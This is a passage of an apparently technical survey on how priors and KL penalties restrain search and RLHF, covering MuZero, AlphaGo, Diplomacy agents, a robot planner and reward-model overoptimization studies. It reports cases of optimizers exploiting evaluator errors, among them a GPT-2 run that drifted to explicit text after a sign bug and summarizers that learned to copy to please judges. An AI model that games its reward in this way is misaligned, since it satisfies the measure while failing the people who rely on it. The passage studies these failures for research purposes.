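This kind of delay saves time whether or not the evaluator makes errors. Testing whether a prior also keeps a search away from those errors requires varying the prior and the source of the scores separately, as He and colleagues did with MuZero.

MuZero has no access to the rules of the game, so it searches inside a learned model. The model converts the current observation into an internal state, then predicts the reward and next internal state for any action. Errors in the predicted rewards distort the search just as errors in a value network would, so the model is part of the evaluator. Jinke He and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness and 20 on Breakout. They saved each agent at several stages of training.

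They first measured the model's errors. From states that the agents reached in their own play, they ran every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. They compared the total reward the model predicted for each sequence with the total the real game gave, then ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error grew as the sequences became less likely, in all three games and at every stage of training. This trend appeared to strengthen as training went on, perhaps because the agents' choices became more predictable.

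The model was similarly inaccurate for play better than that in its training data. When He and colleagues used a model from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, stronger policy, the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. A search using the early model would have had difficulty identifying the later policy as better.

The main experiment compared four searches. Each took its scores from either the learned model or the real game, and used either the agent's own prior or a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. He and colleagues also removed the value network, so that its errors would not affect the comparison, and scored the end of each line by random play inside the model.

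With the learned model and a uniform prior, search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the agent's prior made a large difference, which does not seem to be only a matter of speed. A uniform search spends most of its simulations on poor actions, but when the real game supplied the scores, it caught up as the number of simulations grew. With the learned model, the gap did not appear to close quickly, because more simulations can't repair a search that keeps finding actions the model misjudges. The gap was also larger than with the real game in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

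He et al. tested this explanation directly in Cart Pole, using agents early in training (2,000 steps). When the search used the agent's prior instead of the uniform prior, it explored action sequences with smaller prediction errors, and its visit counts stayed closer to the prior. They conclude that the prior steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

This is the most direct evidence that a prior in a tree search does more than save time, but the Breakout results only partly fit. In Breakout, the difference between the two priors was no larger with the learned model than with the real game, and search inside the learned model never beat playing from the prior alone. The direct check covers only one simple game at one stage of training. He et al. also measured the size of the errors but not their direction, and search can exploit an error only if it is an overestimate.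 Hallak et al. did find overestimates for rarely chosen actions in Breakout, though with a different kind of agent.

The largest reservation is that a prior trained on human play may favor actions that are rare in the evaluator's training data. MuZero's prior and model learn from the same games, so an action with a high prior is usually common in those games. AlphaGo's prior learned from human games, but its evaluator learned from games the program played against itself, so a move common in human play was not necessarily common in the evaluator's training data.

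In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, enough search with the learned model and the agent's prior beat the prior alone, but by much less than search with the real game did. The prior kept the search where the model was fairly accurate, but this also left little room to improve on what the agent already did.

### Visits as a sign of reliability

GumbelAlphaZero, a later variant of AlphaZero, gives all the moves it has not yet searched the same estimated value, based largely on a prior-weighted average of the searched moves' values. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) added a network output that predicts a separate score for each move. This gives the search more information, but the standard program played 9×9 Go worse with it. They attribute this to larger errors in the individual scores of unlikely moves, which training covers less often, and say the weighted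 average reduces the effect of those errors.

They also tested a search that discounts each move's apparent advantage by how uncertain it is. It multiplies the advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²), the share expected to be real when true values and errors are both normally distributed. They assumed that σ² is proportional to 1/n, where n is the move's visit count, so moves with few visits are discounted heavily. PUCT has no such discount and even gives rarely visited moves a larger bonus. Without the extra scores, the new version was about 108 Elo points stronger than the standard one (an expected result of about 65%), and with them it was 277 points stronger (about 83%). The prior and the visit count therefore provide different information about how far to trust a score.

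However, a high visit count can mislead. The assumption about σ² suits errors that vary independently from visit to visit, but a neural network gives the same position the same score every time. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* notes that repeated evaluations therefore do not average out the error, and that several copies of the search run in parallel tend to build similar trees and return similar answers. The error can also draw visits to the move that exploits it. When Oren, Vadocz and colleagues trained their per-move scores, they gave heavily visited moves less weight than the 1/n assumption implies, since such moves often receive many visits partly because their early scores were too high.

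### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move surprised the commentators. Google put the chance that a human would have played that move at 1 in 10,000.

The estimate corresponds to a prior of 0.0001 from a network trained on human games, the same as for the exploit in the tables above. With the constants used there, PUCT would have reached such a move after about 10,000 simulations in an even position and after millions in a favourable one. From then on, the evaluator's score would have determined whether the search favoured the move, as it would for an exploit. A rule that refused every move with a prior this low would have excluded move 37 along with some exploits.

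The prior can't distinguish a brilliant move from one that exploits an evaluator error, because it records only how often people play a move. People may avoid a move because it is bad or because they have never seen what is good about it. The evaluator's score can't distinguish them either, because both kinds of move must score highly for the search to choose them. Other evidence is needed, such as a line of play that reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the true result. AlphaGo's win is evidence of this kind, though a single game is weak evidence about one move.

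Lee's 78th move in the fourth game shows a different drawback of relying on a prior. Google gives it the same 1 in 10,000 chance, and it led to AlphaGo's only defeat of the match. A tree search applies its selection rule to the opponent's replies as well as to its own moves. If the strongest reply has a very low prior, the search examines it late or never, and so overrates ordinary-looking moves that allow it. A prior can thus keep the search from finding the refutation of a bad move, just as it can keep the search from finding an exploit.

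The prior in PUCT also restrains the search less as the search grows. AlphaZero and MuZero train their priors on their own visit counts, so a move that gets many visits because of an evaluator error can start later searches with a higher prior. Human-anchored search avoids both effects by penalizing departures from a fixed model of human play and keeping the penalty's weight constant however long the search runs.

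## Search around an imitated policy in games and robotics

Search around a model of human play made programs stronger in chess, Go and Diplomacy. In chess and Go, they kept getting stronger as the human model's influence weakened. In simulated robotics, search around a cloned policy (one trained to copy a demonstrator) often performed worse than the policy alone. The robotics experiments also included a perfect evaluator, which shows how much of the loss came from evaluator errors.

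### Chess and Go with a human prior

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, put models of human play inside an ordinary PUCT search. For chess they used Maia, a family of networks that each imitate Lichess players of a particular strength. Maia1900, for example, learned from about 10 million games between players rated 1900 to 1999. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. Each network supplied both the prior and the evaluator, so both were learned from human games.

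The search ran 50 simulations per move. Jacob and colleagues varied the exploration constant c, which sets the prior's influence, and measured how often the program's first choice matched the human move. They also played the program against the same network without search.

| c | Chess moves predicted | Chess win rate | Go moves predicted | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
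| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Moderate search improved both strength and prediction. Below c = 2, the predictions got worse while the win rate continued to rise. Moderate search probably improved prediction because people also look ahead. For Maia1900, the best setting raised prediction accuracy by 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and by about 2 points in the slowest games, where players have more time to plan.

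The best value of c depends on the number of simulations, N, because the weight of PUCT's penalty shrinks roughly as c/√N. A search of 10,000 simulations would need a c about 14 times as large as these 50-simulation searches to stay equally close to the human model.

### piKL in no-press Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all move at the same time. Players almost always need allies to win. In the no-press version, they can communicate only through their moves. A player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all seven players' squared counts, so seven equally skilled players average 1/7, or 14.3%.

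PUCT does not suit simultaneous moves, so Jacob and colleagues designed a method called piKL. Each player i looks for the policy πᵢ that maximises

u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ·KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

where u is the evaluator's expected score given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ, τᵢ is a fixed imitation of human play called the anchor policy, and λ is a constant. The search adjusts all the players' policies repeatedly. The search distribution comes first in the penalty, so if the other players' policies settle, the probability of each action a approaches a value proportional to τ(a)·e^(Q(a)/λ), as it would under PUCT with its penalty reversed. Here Q(a) is the action's average score. Jacob and colleagues chose this order for convenience and found that the exact form mattered little for their purposes.

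The formula gives the size of evaluator error needed to overcome the anchor. If people choose an ordinary action with probability 0.9 and an exploit with probability 0.0001, the exploit becomes the more likely choice once its score exceeds the ordinary action's by λ·ln(0.9/0.0001), or about 9.1λ. This threshold is 0.91 when λ = 0.1, nearly the whole range of Diplomacy scores, but only 0.009 when λ = 0.001.

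piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of that policy. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. A mild penalty therefore improved play, unlike in chess and Go, where the weakest anchoring tested gave the strongest program.

This improvement need not come from avoiding evaluator errors. piKL applies the penalty to every player, so it also predicts the other six players more realistically, which helps in a game that depends on cooperation. Even the search without a penalty considered at most 30 actions per player, drawn from those the imitation policy rated most likely, so an action with a probability of 0.0001 would rarely have been available to either search.

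### Diplodocus and Cicero

The evaluator in these experiments learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used piKL to train a new evaluator through self-play. An earlier agent, DORA, had learned by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but weak in the full game with people, because it had learned conventions that people do not share. Another agent, DNVI, started from networks trained on human games but still drifted away from human play during training.

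Bakhtin and colleagues kept the human anchor fixed throughout self-play and replaced the single λ with a range of values, to represent players who follow human habits to different degrees. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that every player's λ lies between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001. By the calculation above, a score advantage of about 0.001 would outweigh a human preference of 9,000 to 1 at that value. The anchor puts little direct limit on Diplodocus's own choices. It mostly affects how Diplodocus expects other players to act and which games its evaluator learns from.

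In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. An agent trained to respond as well as possible to the imitation policy averaged 23%. The standard errors were about 4 points, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the agent that averaged 23% or the best human players.

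Another experiment compared agents that used the same search during play but had been trained differently. DORA and DNVI did far worse than Diplodocus against six copies of a human-like agent. The difference must therefore come from the trained networks. It could come from the evaluator, which in Diplodocus had learned what positions are worth when human-like players continue the game, or from the network that proposes actions.

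*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to the full game with conversation. Its agent, Cicero, uses an anchor policy that depends on the messages players have exchanged. Cicero chooses the action that maximizes u + λ·ln τ, with λ = 0.003, so an advantage of 0.027 would outweigh the same 9,000-to-1 preference. Over 40 online games, its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

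Cicero's search also corrects its imitation of people. An imitation policy may learn to go along with whatever another player proposes, and other players can lie. In one test situation, England asked Cicero, playing France, to withdraw from two positions. The search rejected the plan because it would have left France exposed. Cicero also estimated how each possible message would affect its prospects and discarded messages that lowered them. In 127 situations, experts preferred the accepted messages to the discarded ones 62% of the time.

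All these programs show that search can improve on an imitation of people and still act like them, but they provide little evidence about evaluator errors. None of the experiments replaced the evaluator with a perfect one, so nobody knows how much its errors weakened the programs. The chess and Go searches were short, and strength never fell within the range tested, so there was no over-optimization for the prior to prevent.

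### A robot planner around a cloned policy

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) included the missing comparison. It studied Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI), a common planning method in robotics. At each step, the planner takes the next 20 actions that the cloned policy would perform and makes 256 noisy copies of this plan. It runs each copy in a simulator, and the evaluator scores the results. The planner then averages the copies, weighting each in proportion to e^(score/λ), and performs only the first action of the average.

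These weights maximise the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from equal weights, so the 256 proposals act as the base policy. Bakshi and Bose call the search gentle at λ = 3 and hard at λ = 0.01. If one plan scores a point more than another, it gets 1.4 times the other's weight in gentle search and e^100 times in hard search, so hard search in effect follows the single top plan. Putting all the weight on one plan is still a KL divergence of only ln 256 ≈ 5.5 nats from equal weights. But the planner repeats the choice 150 or 200 times in an episode, so small departures can add up to very different behaviour.

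The evaluator was a small neural network trained on comparisons between pairs of recorded movements. Bakshi and Bose tested two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 2,000 comparisons from crowd workers for each robot, and a simulated arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate. For the arm, the cloned policy imitated ten scripted demonstrations, and the comparisons came either from a simulated judge that made some mistakes or from Bakshi and Bose themselves, who labelled pairs without knowing which was better.

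The planner used the true simulator, so it predicted movements without error. As a control, Bakshi and Bose replaced the learned evaluator with the true reward. The table gives the average true return, which is the total true reward in an episode. "No search" means equal weights for all 256 plans.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
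|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| No search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Learned evaluator, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned evaluator, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Perfect evaluator, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

Hard search with the learned evaluator did worse than the cloned policy in every column. The largest drop, 76%, came with human labels. The arm failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it in 10 out of 10. With a perfect evaluator (the true reward), the same search beat the cloned policy everywhere except on Hopper, which still often fell over because a 20-step plan can end before the fall. Most of Hopper's loss seems to come from the short plans, since search scored only 40 points more with the perfect evaluator than with the learned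 one.

More labels helped on one task but not on another. With 2,000 simulated labels, hard search achieved a return of 948 on the drawer task, compared with 899 for gentle search. On the plate task, hard search achieved only 319, compared with 977 for gentle search.

Bakshi and Bose also plotted true return against the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. Within each task, the results lay close to a single curve. On the walkers, true return rose and then fell as the divergence grew, with peaks at about 1.4 nats for HalfCheetah and 1 nat for Hopper. On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, it fell from the start. A limit on KL could therefore preserve some of the gain on the walkers, but no positive limit would have made search with these evaluators useful on the other two tasks.

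The failure did not depend on the simulator or on the form of the evaluator's input. When the planner used a learned model of the robot's movements, hard search still lowered returns with the learned evaluator, but with the perfect evaluator it raised them above the cloned policy's. An evaluator that scored camera images was as accurate on unseen pairs as the original, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only one run out of ten.

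### Why accurate labels failed

The human labels agreed with the true ranking in 97.6% of the drawer pairs that the labeller could decide. The resulting evaluator failed more completely than any other, even though it had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the usual test. This accuracy ranged from 75% to 97% across the evaluators.

The problem came from the 55 of 300 pairs that the labeller could not decide. When Bakshi and Bose retrained the evaluator with all 300 pairs ordered correctly, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. Removing 55 random pairs gave the same result. When they removed the 55 undecided pairs, the drawer never opened, even though every remaining label was correct.

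A planner depends on these close comparisons because its proposals are all noisy copies of one plan. The two authors later compared pairs of such proposals and called about 70% of them ties. An evaluator can learn from easy pairs that opening a drawer is better than waving an arm, without learning which of two nearly identical reaches will catch the handle. With the human-label evaluator, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

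Held-out pairs come from the same recordings as the training pairs, so they do not test whether an evaluator can rank the planner's proposals. The drawer evaluator trained on 500 simulated labels was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. If scores and returns are both normally distributed, it would order about 52% of proposal pairs correctly. Hopper's evaluator did better on the planner's proposals, where its correlation with the true reward was 0.66, than on individual steps of the recorded data, where it was 0.08.

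Bakshi and Bose found signs of both kinds of error that search magnifies. On the drawer task with simulated labels, hard search raised the evaluator's score for the whole episode while the true return fell. The arm had moved to a corner of the workspace that the recordings never covered and that the evaluator scored too highly, which fits extremal Goodhart. With human labels, and on the plate task, the evaluator's score for the completed episode fell too. The planner kept choosing plans that scored well in advance and then switched to others, which resembles the optimizer's curse repeated at every step. These explanations are Bakshi and Bose's interpretation, and they did not test them separately.

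The window-opening task was an exception, because hard search raised the true return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. Most states in this task were outside the recorded data even without search, so unfamiliar states alone do not make search harmful. Adding noise to the cloned plan did less damage than on the other tasks, and selecting plans with the evaluator more than offset that damage.

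The same weakness appeared in a simpler search that samples N noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action and performs the one with the highest score. Performing a single noisy action gave a return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. With an evaluator trained on 500 pairs, choosing the best of 16 lowered these returns to 530 and 375. With 2,000 pairs, choosing the highest-scoring action beat a single noisy action at every N tested, though even a perfect evaluator could at best match the return of the original action without noise.

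### Repairing the planner

One repair is to penalise disagreement between evaluators. Bakshi and Bose trained five evaluators and used their average score minus one standard deviation. With 500 simulated labels, this raised the drawer return under hard search from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in every run. With human labels, it opened in only one run in ten. Evaluators trained on the same labels share many of their errors, and their disagreement understated the size of those errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

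A second repair sets the strength of the search by testing the evaluator on the planner's own proposals. Someone ranks 100 pairs of proposals, and s is the share that the evaluator orders in the same way. The planner estimates the correlation between scores and true returns as

ρ = sin(π(s − ½))

An evaluator that orders 60% of pairs correctly has a correlation of 0.31, and one that orders 75% correctly has 0.71. If the estimated correlation is zero or below, the planner gives all plans equal weight. Otherwise, it converts the estimate into a search strength with a theorem from the paper, which uses a chi-squared penalty instead of KL.

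When the true returns supplied the rankings, every run on the drawer and plate tasks succeeded. Average returns were 840 on the drawer task with simulated labels, 852 with human labels and 959 on the plate task. With human labels, the method never searched. It was the safest repair tested, but all three averages were below the cloned policy's own returns, so a developer would have done better to run that policy alone on these tasks. On Hopper, the method beat the cloned policy, with 539 against 502.

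A deployed robot would need people to rank the pairs. When the author whose labels had trained the drawer evaluator also ranked the proposals, the method relied too heavily on the evaluator and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. With the other author's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in all ten. Many ties had inflated the evaluator's agreement with the author who had labeled its training data, because only the easy pairs were left. With a correction for ties, the method again succeeded in all ten runs, but no such correction can detect a mistake shared by the evaluator and the person checking it.

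The most effective repair on the drawer task was to label movements that the planner produced. Bakshi and Bose trained an evaluator on 250 simulated labels, ran the planner with it, and used the other 250 labels on the resulting movements. Hard search then scored 834, compared with 504 before, for the same number of labels. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised its score to 975, and it succeeded every time. This beat the cloned policy's 898 and was about as good as using 2,000 labels from the original recordings.

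All these tasks were simulated, most results average ten runs, and the human labels for the arm came from two people. The evaluators were small networks trained on at most 2,000 comparisons. The size of the losses may be different in larger systems, but the gap between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the planner's proposals could occur in any search that compares similar options.

### Policy constraints in model-based control

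Other robot planners learn their evaluator from the planner's own movements. TD-MPC2, for example, learns a model of the robot's surroundings, a policy and an evaluator together, and uses MPPI to choose actions. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that TD-MPC2's evaluator badly overestimated returns in complex tasks. The error was 15% for a simple hopping robot with a 4-dimensional action space, 231% for a trotting dog with 36 dimensions, and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61.

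They trace this to a mismatch between the planner and the learned policy. The evaluator estimates the return from following the learned policy, but the training data contain the planner's actions. Search can also keep an error from being corrected. If the planner looks far enough ahead to avoid an overrated state, the robot never visits that state and the evaluator never learns its true value. The error can then mislead the planner when the robot starts from a different state.

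Lin and colleagues added a term to the policy's training that favours actions the planner has taken before. This reduced overestimation and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on a set of humanoid movement tasks. In two tasks where they tried it, a policy that only copied the planner did almost as well. The base policy in this method is a record of earlier searches and uses no human demonstrations. Lin and colleagues constrain the learned policy but not the planner, arguing that constraining the planner would hinder exploration. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) turns the same idea into an adjustable KL penalty and treats TD-MPC2 as the case where the penalty is zero.

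*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) argues that this constraint solves only part of the problem, because the planner still relies on uncertain scores at the end of each plan. Its method lowers those scores when several evaluators' estimates differ, and also trains the evaluator and policy differently. Compared with Lin and colleagues' method, average returns rose from 98 to 387 on a difficult balancing task and from 199 to 466 on hurdles, but fell from 852 to 658 on running. Results varied widely between training runs, and the changes interacted differently from task to task, so it is unclear how much the penalty for differing estimates contributed.

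*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) also argues for keeping a search close in KL to the policy that produced the evaluator's data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) instead changes the options that the planner samples, to reduce the gap between the planner's candidates and the recorded data. It encodes short sequences of recorded actions as "skills" and uses a KL term to match them to the distribution from which the planner draws its first candidates. Models that predicted the results of ordinary actions had errors several times larger on the planner's candidates than on the recorded data. With the matched skills, the model's error increased less between the two, and its error on the planner's candidates was the lowest in nearly every test, even though it was no more accurate on the recorded data.

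## KL penalties in reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF restrains a language model with the same kind of KL penalty that piKL uses in Diplomacy. The penalty keeps the model's text fluent, but it is less dependable against answers that the reward model overrates, because the right strength depends on how large the reward model's error is, and developers can't see that. Since 2025, several recipes for training reasoning models have omitted the penalty.

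### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where y is an answer sampled from π, r(y) is the reward model's score, π₀ is the base policy and β is a constant. Each nat of divergence costs β points of reward. The best policy has the same form as in piKL:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this expression in place of r(y) turns the objective into

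β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

If one answer scores β points more than another, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by e, about 2.7. An answer that the base policy never gives remains impossible. If β is zero, the objective no longer depends on the base policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it learned earlier.

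### Computing the penalty token by token

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The logarithm of the density ratio is therefore a sum with one term per token:

ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] = Σ ln[π(yₜ)/π₀(yₜ)]

where each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted β times this sum from the reward model's score for the whole answer.

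Suppose the new policy gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the base policy gives them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The logarithms of the new-to-base ratios are 1.10, 0 and −0.22, which add up to 0.88. With β = 0.1, training deducts 0.088 from the answer's score. The deduction can be negative for a single answer, but its average over the policy's own answers is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

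Some newer methods use an estimate of the KL divergence that is never negative, even for a single token. *iGRPO* (2026), a method for training mathematical reasoning, uses ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's base probability divided by its new probability. This has the same average as the log ratio, because ρ averages 1 under the new policy. But training follows the estimate's gradient, which pushes against each sampled token with a weight of 1 − ρ. On average, this is the gradient of the KL divergence with the base policy first, the order that does little to discourage rare options. The weight never exceeds 1, however rare the token was. For a token raised from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5, it is 0.998, compared with ln 500 ≈ 6.2 when training subtracts the log ratio from the reward. Two training methods with the same β and the same formula for the divergence can therefore restrain a model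 very differently.

Runs of the same training recipe can reach different divergences with the same β, so Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training. They changed it by up to 2% per update, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when the divergence was below. The target was 10 nats for a model that writes cheerful text and 6 nats for one that writes vivid descriptions.

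### How β changes the outcome

The formula for the optimum gives exact results for the invented case with one exploit in ten thousand. In this case, the evaluator correctly scores ordinary actions 0 and good actions 1, and the exploit's true value is −100.

| Exploit's score | β | Good actions | Exploit | KL from base policy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No search | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.09 |
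| 5 | 5 | 11.9% | 0.03% | 0.002 nats | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 22.9% | 1.3% | 0.12 nats | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 19.2% | 57% | 4.8 nats | −57 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0002% | over 99.99% | 9.2 nats | −100 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 94.1% | 0.16% | 2.0 nats | 0.79 |

When the exploit scores 5, no β helps much. The true value peaks at about 0.093, near β = 7, compared with 0.090 for the base policy alone. A penalty strong enough to prevent the harm also prevents nearly all of the improvement. A penalty with β = 0.2 works well when the exploit scores 1.1, but when it scores 5, the same β produces the exploit almost every time.

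The true value stays positive as long as good actions, which start out 999 times as probable as the exploit, remain at least 100 times as probable. If the exploit outscores the good actions by g points, this requires

β > g / ln 9.99 ≈ g/2.3

The threshold is 1.74 when the exploit scores 5 and 0.043 when it scores 1.1. A developer who knew g could set β safely, but would also know about the exploit and could correct its score.

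A cap on the divergence does no better. A cap of 2.3 nats would allow a policy that always takes good actions, but the highest-scoring policy under that cap takes the exploit about 29% of the time and has a true value of about −29. The evaluator gives the exploit a score of 5, so a policy that sometimes takes it can score higher within the cap than one that always takes good actions.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

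*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the optimum as an instance of Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence the reward provides about each answer, and π* is the updated belief. Reinforcement learning with the penalty then amounts to finding the model closest to that updated belief.

Under this reading, the penalty is useful even with a perfect evaluator. Without it, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer, or only the top answers if several tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They argue that it is undesirable even if the answer really is the best, because a language model should produce varied text and its probabilities should express uncertainty.

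Under the Bayesian reading, the optimal policy can still favour an exploit when the reward is wrong. In the invented case, the base policy favours ordinary actions over the exploit by 9,000 to 1. At β = 0.5, a score of 5 counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1 for the exploit. Combining these by Bayes' rule gives odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the exploit. A training algorithm that approximated this posterior more accurately would therefore produce a worse result.

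Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given. They acknowledge that language models can exploit its errors, and say that their account offers limited guidance on settings such as β. Their formula also applies the same β to every answer, so it gives as much weight to the score of a strange answer as to that of a familiar one. Someone who knew that the reward model was less accurate on strange answers would discount those scores more, as Smith and Winkler's correction does for noisy options.

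### Fluent text with bad content

Ziegler and colleagues were among the first to use this penalty with a reward model trained on human judgements of language-model text. They used OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue excerpts from books, and asked people to pick the best of four continuations. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vivid description.

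In a test that used an automatic sentiment score, a model trained without the KL penalty wrote gibberish with strings such as "easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a reward for randomness also led to gibberish. Evidently, randomness alone doesn't keep text coherent, and the penalty works because it compares the model with a model of ordinary writing.

An accident reported by Ziegler and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can keep a model's text natural without keeping its content acceptable. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model optimised for negative sentiment. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model stayed close to natural language. Because the instructions told human judges to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model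 soon wrote only text of that kind, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

The evaluator in this case was wrong about everything, a more extreme failure than a rare exploit. The penalty still worked as its formula implies. Training favored the worst-rated text among text that was plausible under the base policy. This included explicit text, because a model of ordinary books and web pages gives such text some probability and is an imperfect guide to what people want. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any judge halt the training, much as workers can stop a Toyota production line by pulling a cord.

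Their summarisation models had a milder version of the problem. The model trained on news articles copied 98% of its sentences whole, and the judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the judges were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The original model already began 10% of its summaries with the article's first three words, and training raised this to 78%. That change alone requires a divergence of only about 1.2 nats. The penalty for it is 0.12 points at the β of 0.1 that they used, where one point is the standard deviation of the original model's scores. A KL penalty does little to discourage behaviour that the base policy already shows. The copying did improve accuracy, as 29 of 30 copied summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model.

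### Measuring over-optimization

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true values. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and measured the result with the large one.

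They searched in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the highest scorer. In both cases the true value first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the curves that fitted best were

Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data and did not derive them from a theory. They did test the best-of-n formula by prediction. They proposed it from data with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats,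 and it then held up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the true value fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference to over-optimization. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true value at almost the same divergence.

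In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and also for the same amount of overoptimization. A limit of 10 nats, for example, is therefore stricter for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without changing the score, and that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

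Most of their reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When they added one and varied β, a stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the small reward model's score, as the formula for the optimum would suggest, but brought no measurable gain in true value. Its effect on true value was therefore the same as that of stopping training early.

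The evidence for this finding is limited to one size of language model and one size of reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend heavily on the training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far each update can move the policy, which slows the growth of the divergence even when β is zero. In addition, they use a large reward model as a substitute for people. It may share errors with the smaller ones, which would make over-optimization look milder than it is.

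Their curve for reinforcement learning also describes over-optimization in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true value and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### How much divergence the data can support

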